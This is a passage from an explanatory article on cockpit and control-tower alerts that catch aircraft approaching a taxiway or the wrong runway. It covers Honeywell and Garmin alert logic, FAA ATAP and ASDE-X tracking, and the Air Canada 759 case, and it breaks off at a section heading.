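# Cockpit and Control-Tower Alerts Against Approaches to the Wrong Runway or a Taxiway

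## What a wrong-surface approach is, and what an alert must know to catch one

A wrong-surface approach is one in which an aircraft lines up to land on a taxiway, the wrong runway or the wrong airport instead of the surface the controller authorised. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, gives much the same definition in *Arrival Alert Notices (AAN)*, its page on warning graphics for airports with a history of misalignment. The error is very unlikely on any single flight, but the *Incorrect Surfaces Study* of the GAJSC, a US committee on general-aviation safety, estimates that about five such approaches or landings happen nationwide each week. The danger depends on what is on the wrong surface. In July 2017 Air Canada flight 759 descended to about 60 ft over a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting to take off,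 according to *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

### Runways, taxiways and how pilots tell them apart

Aircraft take off and land on runways, and they use paved routes called taxiways to travel between the runways and the terminal. Large airports commonly have a taxiway alongside a runway for most of its length, and many have two or three runways side by side. A pilot several miles out may therefore see a few long, straight, parallel strips and has to pick one.

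Under the rule in the FAA's *Section 3. Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, a runway's number is the whole number nearest to one-tenth of the magnetic bearing on which aircraft approach it. A runway approached on a bearing of about 280 degrees is runway 28, and the same pavement approached from the other end is runway 10. Parallel runways share a number, so airports add L, C or R for left, centre or right, and only that word distinguishes them in spoken instructions.

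Paint and lights distinguish runways from taxiways. Runway markings are white and include the runway number, a block of stripes at the threshold (where the landing surface begins), a broken centreline, and two broad bars about 1,000 ft past the threshold that pilots aim for. Taxiway markings are yellow, with a single continuous centreline no more than a foot wide. At night, white lights outline the runway and green lights mark its threshold, according to the FAA's *Chapter 2. Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids* (2015). Taxiways have blue edge lights and, in places, green centreline lights. People who do not know the difference may easily confuse the two sets of lights, according to the National Aviation Academy's training page *runway lights*.

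In a notice to pilots, the FAA (2018) named parallel runways as a common factor in wrong-surface landings and said that differences in their size or surface colour may confuse pilots. A wide, pale runway attracts the eye even when the controller has assigned the narrow, dark one beside it.

### Clearances, visual approaches and the instrument landing system

At an airport with a control tower, the controller assigns each arriving aircraft a runway and then issues a landing clearance, a spoken authorisation to land on that runway. The pilot repeats the clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. This "readback" catches a pilot who has misheard, but it does little to prevent wrong-surface approaches. In the FAA's 2018 list, pilots who landed on the wrong runway had frequently read the clearance back correctly. According to another FAA notice, pilots repeat the right runway and then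 fly to the one they usually use or expect.

How much help pilots have in finding the runway depends on the type of approach. On an instrument approach, they follow a published path defined by radio beams or satellite positions down to a minimum height, and land only if they can then see the runway or its lights. On a visual approach, they find and follow the runway by eye. The FAA's *Section 4. Arrival Procedures* allows this when the cloud base is at least 1,000 ft above the airport, visibility is at least 3 miles, and the pilot can see either the airport or the aircraft ahead. A pilot can meet these conditions before picking out the assigned runway. Visual approaches shorten flight paths and reduce workload for pilots and controllers, and airlines use them routinely in good weather. Most wrong-surface events also happen in good weather, and AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings*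 gives the FAA's figure of more than 90 percent in daylight.

The usual backup is the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio beams that serves one runway. One transmitter, the localizer, stands at the far end of the runway and sends a beam along its centreline. Another, the glide slope, stands beside the touchdown area and marks a descent path, normally 3 degrees above the horizontal. A cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the descent path. According to the FAA's *Section 1. Navigation Aids*, technicians adjust the localizer so that the full range of the display, from hard left to hard right, covers 700 ft at the runway threshold. An aircraft 350 ft to one side there gets a full-scale deflection, so a pilot about to land on a taxiway 400 ft from the runway centreline would see the indicator all the way to one side.

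The same error moves the indicator less when the aircraft is farther out, because the beam widens with distance from its antenna. If the antenna stands 11,000 ft beyond the threshold, full scale is 350 ft to either side at the threshold and about 930 ft at 3 nautical miles from it. A 400 ft offset at 3 nautical miles therefore moves the indicator less than halfway to full scale.

On a visual approach this guidance is optional. The FAA encourages pilots to use navigation aids to confirm their alignment, but the pilots must tune the right frequency and then look at the display. On flight 759 the airline's procedure required the first officer to enter the ILS frequency by hand, which no other approach in its A320 database required. He missed the step and the captain did not notice. A Delta crew had landed on the correct runway about four minutes earlier. They had also doubted which strip was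 which, so they checked the lateral guidance from their flight computer, and they finally confirmed the runway when they made out the painted "28R" at an estimated 300 ft. Lateral guidance helped the Delta pilots because they had it on display and were already suspicious. An automatic alert can help pilots who suspect nothing, because a computer makes the comparison on every approach and interrupts the pilots or the controller when something does not match.

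### Where the position comes from

That comparison starts from the aircraft's position, and four sources can supply it.

- GPS. A receiver on the aircraft times signals from satellites and computes its own position from them. Cockpit alerts rely on this source.
- Radar. A ground antenna sends out pulses and measures the direction and delay of what comes back. Basic radar needs no equipment on the aircraft.
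- Multilateration. Several ground receivers pick up the same transmission from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers ground signals with an identity code. The small differences in arrival time fix the aircraft's position.
- ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). The aircraft transmits its own position, normally from its GPS receiver, several times within a few seconds, for anyone with a suitable receiver.

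The FAA's *Runway Safety* describes two airport surveillance systems, ASDE-X and ASSC, that merge ground-based sources with aircraft broadcasts into one display for tower controllers. ASSC covers the airport surface and the approach and departure paths within a few miles. Besides improving accuracy, merging the sources reduces dependence on GPS. An error in an aircraft's GPS receiver could mislead its cockpit alert and also distort its ADS-B broadcast, but radar and multilateration measure the aircraft's position without relying on that receiver. GPS can also fail over a whole region, so the FAA keeps a reduced network of older radio beacons in service.

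To work out where an aircraft is going to land, a system needs its position, direction of travel and height. It also needs enough successive positions to tell a steady approach from a turn.

### Three questions an alert may answer

Alerts differ mainly in what they compare the aircraft's path with. The information they need grows with the question.

| Question | Information needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
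|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft lined up with any runway? | Position, path and a runway map | Approach to a taxiway | Approach to the wrong runway, including one at the wrong airport |
| Is it lined up with the cleared runway? | The same, plus the clearance | Approach to a taxiway, the wrong runway or the wrong airport | Approach to a closed runway that the controller cleared by mistake |
| Is the runway ahead open? | Position, path and map, plus current closure information | Approach to a closed runway | Approach to an open runway other than the cleared one |

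The simplest of these checks is whether the aircraft is lined up with any runway at all. It needs a map with the location, direction and length of each runway, which seldom change, and it does not need to know the controller's clearance. It therefore gives no alert when a pilot lines up with an adjacent runway, or with a runway at an airport a few miles short of the destination. In its report on flight 759, the NTSB distinguished this check from the more demanding one. It favoured equipping aircraft that land at the main US airports with a system that alerts pilots when they are not aligned with a runway, "and/or" one that alerts them when they are not aligned with the runway for which they have clearance.

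To compare an aircraft's path with its cleared runway, an alerting system needs the clearance, which a controller gives by radio and someone must then enter into a computer. In the cockpit, the runway the crew selected in the flight computer can stand in for the clearance. On the ground, the runway assignment in the controllers' system can do the same. Both work only if the entry is correct and was updated after any change. Some flights have no cleared runway. Where an airport has no tower, or the tower has closed for the night, FAA rules have controllers clear a visual approach to the airport only, so only the pilots know which runway they mean to use.

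Closures are harder to keep up with than the map or the clearance, since a runway can close for a few hours. Pilots learn of them from a NOTAM, a written notice of temporary changes, and from ATIS, the airport's recorded information broadcast. Airports may place a yellow cross, sometimes raised and lighted, at each end of a closed runway, but the FAA warns that there may be no visual sign. At San Francisco in 2017, the neighbouring runway, 28L, had closed for the night at 23:00. The flight papers and ATIS message included the closure, and a flashing white X stood at each end of the runway. Neither pilot of flight 759 had the closure in mind during the approach, and the NTSB noted that the manufacturer had not designed the marker to draw the attention of a crew approaching a different runway.

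A closure can also cover only part of a runway. Construction may move the threshold down the strip for a few hours to several months. In the FAA's sample notice, "10/28 W 900 CLSD" means the western 900 ft of runway 10/28 is closed. A stored map that is months old would still place the landing surface at the old threshold. To determine which part of the runway is open, a system would need a feed of current notices in a form a computer can interpret.

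### The time budget

Airliners land at roughly 140 knots, or about 236 ft a second. At that speed, an aircraft one nautical mile from the threshold reaches it in about 26 seconds, and one 3,000 ft away reaches it in under 13 seconds. By the FAA's figures, an aircraft on a normal 3-degree path is about 200 ft high when it is some 3,500 ft out, which leaves about 15 seconds.

In that time, the message must finish sounding, the pilots must understand it and decide to go around (break off the landing and climb away), and the aircraft must respond. Flight 759 covered about 700 ft and sank nearly 30 ft further in the three seconds after the pilots advanced the throttles, before it began to climb. An alert in the tower takes longer to have an effect, because the controller must see what is wrong and then reach the crew on a radio frequency shared with other aircraft.

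### Nuisance alerts, missed alerts and saves

Designers could gain time by sounding the alert further out, but correct approaches often look wrong at that distance. The visual approach that flight 759 was flying comes in at an angle and turns 14 degrees right, onto the line of the runway, about 3.6 nautical miles from the edge of the airfield. Until that turn, aircraft on the procedure are not pointed at their runway. Small offsets can be normal even close in. The San Francisco controller, for example, saw flight 759's symbol just to the right of the runway centreline and took this as normal for that approach. In a side-step, controllers clear an aircraft for an instrument approach to one runway and a landing on a parallel runway no more than 1,200 ft away, so a correct flight is lined up with the neighbouring runway for part of its descent.

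An alert in such a case is a nuisance alert, which follows the system's rules but does not correspond to a real hazard. Only a change to the rules will remove it, because the equipment is not broken. A missed alert is a wrong-surface approach on which no alert sounded. The cause may be a fault, missing equipment in the aircraft or tower, or the system's design. For example, a system that checks only whether an aircraft is lined up with any runway will not alert when the aircraft is lined up with the wrong parallel.

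Reducing missed alerts generally means more nuisance alerts, and because wrong-surface approaches are so rare the exchange is steep. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten approaches in a million line up with the wrong surface. A cautious setting catches eight of them and also sounds on one in 10,000 of the correct approaches, which makes 100 nuisance alerts. A more sensitive setting, which sounds earlier and tolerates smaller offsets, catches all ten but sounds on one correct approach in 1,000. That makes 1,000 nuisance alerts, so the two extra catches have cost 900 more interruptions. In general, if p is the share of approaches that are wrong, d the share of those that the system detects, and f the share of correct approaches on which it sounds, the proportion of alerts that are genuine is

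pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Because p is so small here, the result depends mostly on f. The proportion in the example falls from about 7 percent to 1 percent. Each nuisance alert may cause a needless go-around, and a crew that has heard many of them may be slower to act on a real one.

A save is a wrong-surface approach recorded as broken off because of an alert. Deciding whether the alert was the cause takes judgement, because pilots sometimes notice the error themselves in the same few seconds. On flight 759, the crew pushed the throttles forward four seconds before the controller told them to go around. If a tower alarm had prompted that instruction, a count based only on the alarm and the outcome could have listed the flight as a save.

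## How cockpit alerts compare the aircraft's position with a runway map

Many airliners already carry a computer that can check whether the aircraft is lined up with a runway, called the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS). The US avionics maker Honeywell introduced it in 1996 to warn pilots of rising ground. It compares the aircraft's position with stored maps of terrain, tall obstacles and runways. Honeywell later used the same computer and runway data for runway alerts. Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Adds Critical Runway Safety Protection* dates the first version, the Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS), to 2004, and its successors, SmartRunway and SmartLanding, to about five years later. All three are software options for the EGPWS, so an aircraft with a suitable computer and a GPS receiver needs no new sensors.

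### Inputs

The main input is a GPS position. Honeywell's technical description, *SmartRunway/SmartLanding Functions of the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System* (2010), requires a receiver with a resolution of 50 ft or better, which is fine enough to distinguish a runway from a taxiway 400 ft to one side. GPS also supplies the track, the direction in which the aircraft moves over the ground. The track is a better guide than the direction of the nose because pilots landing in a crosswind often point the nose slightly into the wind.

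The computer uses height above the airport's elevation for the call that names a runway, and radio altitude for the taxiway alert. An instrument on the aircraft measures radio altitude by timing a radio signal's return from the ground directly below.

The alerts also need a runway database. The EGPWS held runway data before RAAS existed, but Honeywell re-checked the accuracy of each airport's data before letting the runway alerts use it. It began with major commercial airports and gave priority to others on its customers' routes. The alerts do not operate at airports whose data Honeywell has not verified.

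They also switch off when GPS accuracy falls below a set limit because of poor satellite geometry, reflected signals or interference. Honeywell classed the functions as advisory, so an aircraft may depart without them, and they have no dedicated failure light. If the airline has activated any of the caution-level alerts, a general ground-proximity "inoperative" light also covers these functions. Otherwise the crew would learn of a fault only on the ground, from a self-test or an optional status message.

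### Which option includes which call

Honeywell uses "RAAS" both as the name of its 2004 product and, in the 2010 description, as the heading for every runway call in the newer software. The taxiway landing alert appears under that heading, which makes it look like part of the original RAAS. But Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes SmartRunway as the RAAS functions plus improvements, and lists taxiway landing among the improvements.

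The NTSB report on Air Canada flight 759 attributes a taxiway landing alert to SmartRunway, yet the simulation that the NTSB requested used SmartLanding. The two fit together because, according to Honeywell's 2010 description, SmartLanding includes the RAAS calls that occur in the air and during the landing roll, and the taxiway landing alert is one of those. The feature table on Honeywell's product page, *Runway Awareness and Advisory System*, also marks taxiway landing for two of the three products.

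| Function | RAAS | SmartRunway | SmartLanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the runway ahead on approach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts to a landing on a taxiway | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts to a takeoff from a taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alerts to an unstable approach or a long landing | No | No | Yes |

An airline that buys an option also loads a configuration file that turns individual functions on or off, and it may fit a cockpit switch that silences them. The taxiway alert may therefore be active on one aircraft with SmartLanding but not on another.

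### The "Approaching" call

The first call that can reveal a wrong-surface approach is a routine one. On a normal landing, a voice announces "Approaching" and the runway's name, such as "Approaching Two-Five-Right". According to Honeywell, four conditions must hold at once:

- The aircraft is between 750 and 300 ft above the airport.
- It is within 3 nautical miles of the near end of the runway.
- Its track is within 20 degrees of the runway's direction.
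- It is inside a corridor around the runway centreline. The permitted distance to either side is the runway's width plus 100 ft for each nautical mile to go, and at most the width plus 200 ft.

On a 3-degree path, an aircraft 3 nautical miles out is about 1,000 ft high, so height is usually the last condition it meets. It descends through 750 ft about 14,300 ft from touchdown, which at 140 knots is about a minute before landing. The computer holds the call back between 550 and 450 ft, where many crews make or hear a standard 500 ft height call. Airlines can move this gap to between 450 and 350 ft for Airbus aircraft, which have a call at 400 ft. If other messages delay the call until the aircraft is below 300 ft, the computer cancels it.

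When two runways meet the conditions, the voice announces "Approaching Runways" and gives a name once the software can distinguish them. It makes one call for each runway the aircraft lines up with. A crew that follows the ILS to one runway and then side-steps to the parallel runway would normally hear both names.

The pilots must compare the name with the runway in their clearance. Honeywell instructs them to verify the aircraft's position if the call conflicts with what they expect, and to contact the controller if necessary. The call can therefore help them catch an approach to the wrong parallel runway, which the taxiway alert cannot detect. However, a pilot who has mistaken one runway for the other has to notice a single different word, "Left" instead of "Right", in a call that comes in the same voice and at the same volume as on every other landing.

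The crew of an aircraft approaching a taxiway should hear no runway name, but silence is weak evidence of an error because other warnings can displace the call and GPS can drop out. Honeywell cautions that a missing call does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is approaching something other than a runway.

The corridor is widest when the aircraft descends through 750 ft, a little over 2 nautical miles from the runway. For a runway 200 ft wide, like San Francisco's 28L and 28R, it then extends 400 ft to either side. An aircraft lined up with a taxiway 400 ft from such a runway would be flying along the edge of the corridor, so its pilots might hear the runway announced even though they were lined up with the taxiway. A mile out, the corridor has narrowed to 300 ft to either side, but the software has no callout to withdraw the earlier one. For a runway 150 ft wide, the corridor never extends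 beyond 350 ft to either side, so the same aircraft would stay outside it.

### The "Caution Taxiway" alert

The taxiway landing alert does not depend on the pilots remembering which runway they were assigned. The voice announces "Caution Taxiway, Caution Taxiway", once, when three conditions hold:

- Radio altitude is between 250 and 150 ft.
- The aircraft is not climbing at 450 ft a minute or more.
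- It is within 5 nautical miles of a runway in the database but not lined up with one.

The climb condition prevents the alert from sounding once a crew has begun a go-around, and the distance condition prevents it from sounding on low flights far from any airport. The message plays at the same volume as the EGPWS's other cautions and warnings, which is louder than the routine runway name. By default, it also lights the ground-proximity caution lamp. Some airlines add text on the terrain display, which the pilots see only if the display is in terrain mode or can switch to it automatically. Honeywell instructs pilots to confirm the aircraft's position and "initiate go-around if appropriate".

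The window for the alert, between 250 ft and 150 ft, lasts about 8 seconds for an aircraft flying at 140 knots on a 3-degree descent over flat ground. The distance to touchdown is the height divided by 0.0524, the tangent of 3 degrees. At 250 ft, the aircraft is about 4,770 ft from touchdown and covers that distance in about 20 seconds. At 150 ft, it is about 2,860 ft away and has about 12 seconds left.

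Suppose the pilots need five seconds to hear the message and push the throttles forward, and the aircraft then sinks another 30 ft before climbing, as flight 759 did. The aircraft would descend to about 160 ft if the alert sounds at 250 ft, and to under 60 ft if it sounds at 150 ft. The second airliner waiting on the San Francisco taxiway was an Airbus A340, 55 ft tall according to the NTSB. An aircraft that is off the runway line all the way down should get the alert near the top of the window, and in a simulation of flight 759 it came at 235 ft. The 150 ft case applies to an aircraft that swings away from the runway at low height, and no alert sounds below 150 ft.

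Uneven ground changes these times, because radio altitude is the aircraft's height above whatever is directly below it. If a runway is on a plateau 100 ft higher than the land before it, an aircraft over the lower land at a radio altitude of 250 ft is only 150 ft above the runway, so its crew would have about 12 seconds instead of 20.

### Why the alert needs no map of taxiways

According to Honeywell's description, the system has no information about where taxiways are. It infers that the aircraft is approaching a taxiway when the aircraft is low, an airport is near and no runway lies ahead. The only map it needs for this is one of runways. It would give the same alert on an approach to a road or a field within 5 nautical miles of a runway.

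The companion takeoff alert works the same way. It announces "On Taxiway" when an aircraft on the ground exceeds 40 knots without being lined up with a runway. Honeywell warns that fast taxiing on a ramp, the parking area near the terminal, will also trigger it.

A system that named the taxiway would need surveyed positions for every taxiway at the airport, updated whenever the airport rebuilt its pavement. The software could then check both that no runway lies ahead and that a known taxiway does, which would help distinguish a real taxiway approach from an approach to a runway missing from the database. The name would add little for the pilots at 250 ft, because they have to go around whichever taxiway is ahead.

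Neither kind of map contains the clearance, and Honeywell's 2010 description adds that RAAS has no knowledge of what the crew intends either.

### Comparing the runway ahead with the one in the flight plan

Garmin, a US avionics maker, also uses the runway that the pilots entered in the flight computer. Its SurfaceWatch software has two landing alerts. Garmin's *Taxiway Landing* (2026) describes one that is much like Honeywell's. It sounds when the aircraft is on final approach, below 250 ft above the ground, within one nautical mile of a runway threshold and not lined up with a runway. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft is still about 370 ft high one nautical mile from the threshold, so the 250 ft limit normally determines when the alert sounds, and the pilots get the same 20 seconds. Because of the shorter distance limit, an approach to a road three miles from the airport would not set it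 off. Garmin's *Alerts* (2026) lists the voice call as "Not a Runway", which describes the test more exactly than Honeywell's wording.

The other alert is "Check Runway". According to Garmin's *Check Runway* (2026), it has the same height and distance limits, but it sounds when the aircraft is lined up with a runway other than the one in the active flight plan. The display then shows the destination airport, the runway ahead and the distance to it. The alert can therefore catch an approach to the wrong parallel runway, which a check against the map alone misses.

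Garmin made the alert an amber caution instead of a red warning because controllers fairly often move an aircraft to a parallel runway. If the pilots accept the change but do not update the flight plan, they hear a nuisance "Check Runway" alert on a correct approach. Pilots have a reason not to update the flight plan, since typing during the last minutes of an approach takes attention away from flying.

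If the pilots enter the wrong runway and then fly to it, the software gives no alert because the runway ahead matches the flight plan. One mistaken belief may lead to both actions. A crew that usually lands on 28L may select 28L out of habit, read back a clearance for 28R and then fly to 28L. The software also cannot make the comparison if the flight plan has no arrival runway. The check works best when the error begins after the entry, for example when pilots select the correct runway but then visually mistake its neighbour for it.

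The table sets out what each function would do in five situations, assuming that GPS works and the map is current.

| Situation | Honeywell's runway name | Either maker's taxiway alert | Garmin's "Check Runway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lined up with a taxiway | Usually silent | Sounds | Silent |
| Lined up with the wrong parallel, cleared runway in the flight plan | Names the wrong runway | Silent | Sounds |
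| Lined up with the wrong parallel, which is also in the flight plan | Names the wrong runway | Silent | Silent |
| Lined up with the cleared runway after a late change, old runway still in the flight plan | Names the cleared runway | Silent | Sounds (nuisance) |
| Lined up with a closed runway that is in the flight plan | Names the closed runway | Silent | Silent |

SurfaceWatch is an optional feature of Garmin's integrated flight decks, from the G1000 NXi to the G5000, according to Garmin's *Terminal Environment Safety*. These flight decks are common in light aircraft and business jets. A third manufacturer, Rockwell Collins, was developing a comparable system in 2018, when the NTSB reported on flight 759.

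### Out-of-date maps and closed runways

According to the Honeywell pilot's guide, Honeywell announces new editions of its runway database in a service bulletin and distributes them on a memory card, which a technician inserts in a slot on the front of the computer. The guide recommends that each operator have a policy of keeping the database current. If an operator skips several editions, the alert still works but relies on an old map.

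Errors in the map can cause false alerts or prevent needed ones. If an airport opens a new runway before the aircraft's database includes it, a crew making a correct approach may hear "Caution Taxiway". If the airport turns an old runway into a taxiway and the database still lists it as a runway, the software will treat an approach to it as normal and may even announce its former name. The second error is worse, since nothing prompts the crew to doubt the map. Honeywell notes that small errors in a runway's recorded position can also delay an alert or cause an unwanted one.

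The 2011 database included only runways at least 3,500 ft long. That limit suits airliners, but a business aircraft may correctly land on a shorter strip beside a longer runway. Under the rule as Honeywell wrote it, the software would find no runway ahead and announce a taxiway.

SurfaceWatch takes its runway positions from the flight deck's navigation database, as Garmin's *Distance Remaining Callouts* explains. Garmin's *SurfaceWatch (Optional)* (2026) states that known irregularities in the data cause erroneous alerts at some airports. It advises turning SurfaceWatch off there if the pilots have visual confirmation that they are lined up correctly. This stops the erroneous alerts but also removes protection against wrong-surface approaches, because pilots making such an approach usually believe they have this confirmation.

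Neither company's alerts take account of temporary closures. According to Honeywell's description, its system does not use the notices that announce closures, and the company assumes that crews know about them. Garmin's software also has no data from these notices or from the recorded airport broadcast. At San Francisco on the night of flight 759, a crew in a RAAS-equipped aircraft that lined up with the closed runway 28L would have heard "Approaching Two-Eight-Left", just as if the runway were open.

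### Alerts about traffic on the runway

Honeywell's newest runway product, SURF-A (Surface Alerts), addresses a different hazard by warning pilots who are landing or taking off that another aircraft is on the runway or about to be. It uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast over ADS-B to check for possible conflicts within the next 30 seconds, according to Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Cockpit Alerting Software*. The four calls are "traffic on runway", "traffic on final", "traffic intersecting runway" and "traffic behind". Ryan's *Honeywell Nears Certification for New Runway Incursion Alert System* describes alerts 30 and 15 seconds before a potential collision.

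RAAS compares one aircraft's position with a map of fixed objects. SURF-A also needs the positions of other aircraft, and it can include only those that broadcast them. Honeywell designates SURF-A for runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it should not be, and RAAS for wrong-surface operations.

If a crew lined up with the wrong parallel runway and another aircraft was waiting on it, Honeywell's SURF-A should warn of the traffic but would not alert the crew to the wrong runway. It would help less in a repeat of flight 759, where the four airliners were on a taxiway, because Honeywell describes alerts for aircraft that enter, cross or occupy a runway. A taxiway alert would still be necessary, and it would sound whether or not anything was on the taxiway.

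Honeywell expects certification of SURF-A on the Boeing 757, 737 NG and 737 MAX by the end of 2026, while Ryan's earlier article gave the first half of that year. Another version, SURF-IA, adds a map display of traffic. Garmin has already certified a comparable function, Runway Occupancy Awareness, which also relies on GPS and ADS-B, according to FLYING's *Garmin Launches Software to Warn of Potential Runway Incursions*.

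### Which aircraft have the alerts

SmartRunway and SmartLanding run on the Mark V, V-A and VII models of EGPWS and are available for most Airbus and Boeing aircraft, according to Honeywell Aerospace's *SmartRunway and SmartLanding*. Many aircraft could potentially use them, since AVweb put the number with an EGPWS at more than 20,000 when the FAA certified the original RAAS.

Far fewer aircraft have the runway options. AIN's *Honeywell Expands Runway Safety Toolset with Surf-A* (2025) reports that Southwest Airlines is activating SmartRunway and SmartLanding across its whole Boeing 737 fleet. By June 2025 it had done so on more than 700 aircraft, using the EGPWS computers already on board. The article's author, Wilder, cites Honeywell's estimate that about 5,000 commercial aircraft, or 20 to 25 percent of the world fleet, have the functions. She names Alaska Airlines as an early adopter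 and says wider use will depend on regulators and airline training schedules.

These figures come from the manufacturer and count aircraft that have the software, whether or not the taxiway alert is active. Honeywell Aerospace lists Emirates, Alaska, Ryanair and Southwest as airlines that have adopted "elements of" the products across their fleets. Each airline chooses its own functions, so the list does not show which of them have turned on "Caution Taxiway".

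Older aircraft may need a GPS receiver as well as new software. The Air Canada A320 that flew over the taxiway in 2017 had a Mark V EGPWS but no RAAS, SmartLanding or GPS receiver. The NTSB found that only some of the airline's 42 aircraft of that type had GPS at the time. By June 2018, the airline said that all of them did. Honeywell sells versions of the EGPWS computer with a built-in receiver for aircraft that have no other source of GPS data.

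## How control-tower alerts predict where an arriving aircraft will land

A warning from the control tower can protect an aircraft that has no runway alerts of its own, such as the Air Canada A320 at San Francisco, because the equipment is on the ground and the controller radios the warning to the pilots. The FAA has two such alerts, ATAP and ARV. ATAP is an addition to ASDE-X and ASSC, the surface surveillance systems at large airports. ARV is a function of STARS, the system controllers use to follow flights in the airspace around airports. Both alerts predict from an aircraft's track which surface it is heading for, and sound an alarm if it should not land there.

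### How ASDE-X and ASSC build a track

ASDE-X and ASSC use their own radar, multilateration and ADS-B reports. They also receive positions from the terminal radar, which follows aircraft much farther out, and each flight's identity from the flight-tracking system. A processor merges the reports into a single target, which the controller sees on a map of the airport.

A typical tracker merges sensor reports in three steps. It first uses an aircraft's last position and speed to estimate where the aircraft should be when the next report arrives. It then matches the report to the nearest estimate, so that a radar echo and an ADS-B broadcast from one aircraft do not become two targets. Finally, it moves the estimate towards the reported position, and moves it further when the sensor is more accurate. The corrected positions also give the aircraft's direction and speed, which the alerts need to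 predict where it will land.

Radar can keep tracking an aircraft when the other sensors fail, although a radar echo doesn't identify the aircraft. If multilateration and ADS-B both fail, the system automatically switches to a radar-only mode and keeps operating, according to the FAA's instructions for tower supervisors, *Section 7. Safety Logic Systems Operations Supervisor/CIC Procedures*. This fallback is becoming more important because the FAA is ending its use of multilateration, as it explains in *Notice JO 7210.947 ASDE System Operation*. An airport without multilateration has only radar if ADS-B fails, which could happen in a regional GPS failure.

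The system can also track an aircraft only where it has coverage. On the night of the San Francisco overflight, the aircraft disappeared from the controller's display for the last 12 seconds of the approach, according to an FAA report to Congress on runway safety (FAA, 2020). At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 2,800 ft in that time. The FAA has since extended ASSC coverage there to include the approach to the taxiway, so such an aircraft stays on the display longer.

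### From closed runways to taxiways

The safety logic in ASDE-X and ASSC began as a check for conflicts on runways. For an arriving aircraft, it extends the track forward and finds which runway on a stored map the extended track meets. An alarm sounds in the tower if the projected paths of two aircraft, or of an aircraft and a vehicle, could lead to a collision.

The test for a closed runway is simpler because no aircraft should land there. A projected landing sets off the alarm even if the runway is empty. Supervisors enter a runway as closed when it will be out of use for an extended period, and they must keep the alert logic set to the runways in use.

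ATAP applies its closed-runway rule to taxiways, treating them as permanently closed to arrivals. The alarm does not depend on whether other aircraft are waiting there or on the controller's clearance, because no clearance could make the landing correct. Honeywell's cockpit alert detects an approach to a taxiway by finding no runway ahead, but ATAP projects the aircraft onto a particular surface, so its map must include the taxiways. When an airport plans construction that will change its pavement, the tower must ask FAA engineers for a new map 30 to 45 days ahead.

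Tower staff can also adjust the logic to reduce unwanted alarms. Heavy rain produces false radar targets, so supervisors may select a rain configuration that keeps the core alerts. Construction near a runway can set off alarms, so staff can mark the site on the map as an area for the software to ignore. For persistent false alerts, a supervisor may switch to a limited configuration that suppresses them, but must log the reason and call technicians. If staff cannot determine the cause of an alert, the FAA instructs them to treat it as false.

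The FAA turned down a request for a taxiway alert in 2011, and the NTSB asked for one again after flight 759. By then the FAA was testing such an alert at Seattle-Tacoma, where ATAP entered service in 2018.

### How finely the prediction must distinguish two surfaces

At Seattle, taxiway B lies 407 ft from runway 16L. From d ft in front of the runway, the angle between the two is arctan(407/d), so it widens as the aircraft approaches. The table gives this angle at four distances, along with the sideways speed that would take an aircraft flying at 140 knots from the line of the runway to the taxiway by the time it reached the threshold.

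| Distance from the threshold | Angle between runway and taxiway | Sideways speed from one to the other | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 1.3 degrees | 5 ft a second | 77 seconds |
| 2 nautical miles | 1.9 degrees | 8 ft a second | 51 seconds |
| 1 nautical mile | 3.8 degrees | 16 ft a second | 26 seconds |
| 3,000 ft | 7.7 degrees | 32 ft a second | 13 seconds |

An aircraft 2 nautical miles out on the runway's extended centerline will end up over the taxiway if it flies 1.9 degrees to one side. Suppose each reported position may be wrong by 20 ft to either side. If the software compares two positions three seconds apart, the aircraft has flown about 710 ft between them, and the calculated direction may be wrong by about 3 degrees, which is more than the 1.9 degrees that separate the runway from the taxiway. With positions ten seconds apart, the possible error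 falls to about 1 degree, but the aircraft has used ten of the 51 seconds it had left. A good tracker reduces the error by using every report in between, but it still needs more time to be more certain.

An aircraft flying parallel to the runway and in line with the taxiway is easier to identify, because its offset is 407 ft at every distance, but a pilot 2 nautical miles out may still correct it. Correcting it from 3,000 ft out would require moving sideways at about 32 ft a second, so an alarm there is much less likely to be a nuisance, but it leaves only 13 seconds to respond.

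Close parallel runways are harder for the software to handle than a runway and a taxiway, because aircraft can correctly land on either runway. The software therefore also needs the runway assignment and must allow for side-steps. This is true even when the angle between the runways is wider than the angle at Seattle, as it is for two runways 700 ft apart, which are separated by about 3.3 degrees when viewed from 2 nautical miles away.

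When parallel runways have staggered thresholds, the time remaining also depends on which runway the pilot has chosen. If one runway starts 3,000 ft beyond its neighbour, an aircraft 3,000 ft from the nearer threshold will reach it in 13 seconds but needs 25 seconds to reach the other. Height can help identify the pilot's choice, because an aircraft on a 3-degree path to the farther runway would be about 157 ft higher at that point. However, pilots on visual approaches do not all fly 3 degrees, and an aircraft that is low for the farther runway looks normal for the nearer one. Alignment errors are more common at airports with close, offset parallel runways and at those where the thresholds of intersecting runways are near each other, according to FAA data reported in AIN's *FAA Introduces More Airport Arrival Alert Notices* (2024). Some of the layouts that make prediction difficult therefore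 also confuse pilots.

Late turns leave even less time. During a turn of 3 degrees a second, a common rate, the straight line projected ahead of an aircraft 1 nautical mile out moves sideways about 320 ft each second at the threshold. It would cross the 407 ft between Seattle's runway and taxiway in a little more than a second, so it can't reliably predict where the aircraft will land until the turn ends. Light aircraft often join the final approach close in. One that completes its turn half a nautical mile out at 90 knots has 20 seconds left, and the software needs some of that time to establish a steady track. These aircraft matter because the FAA attributes 83 percent of wrong-surface landings to general-aviation pilots.

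The FAA has modified the STARS and ASDE-X displays so that they can show each runway's centreline extended out along the approach. The line makes it easier for controllers to see for themselves when an arriving aircraft is offset. Unlike an alarm, it helps only a controller who is looking at the display.

### Approach Runway Verification

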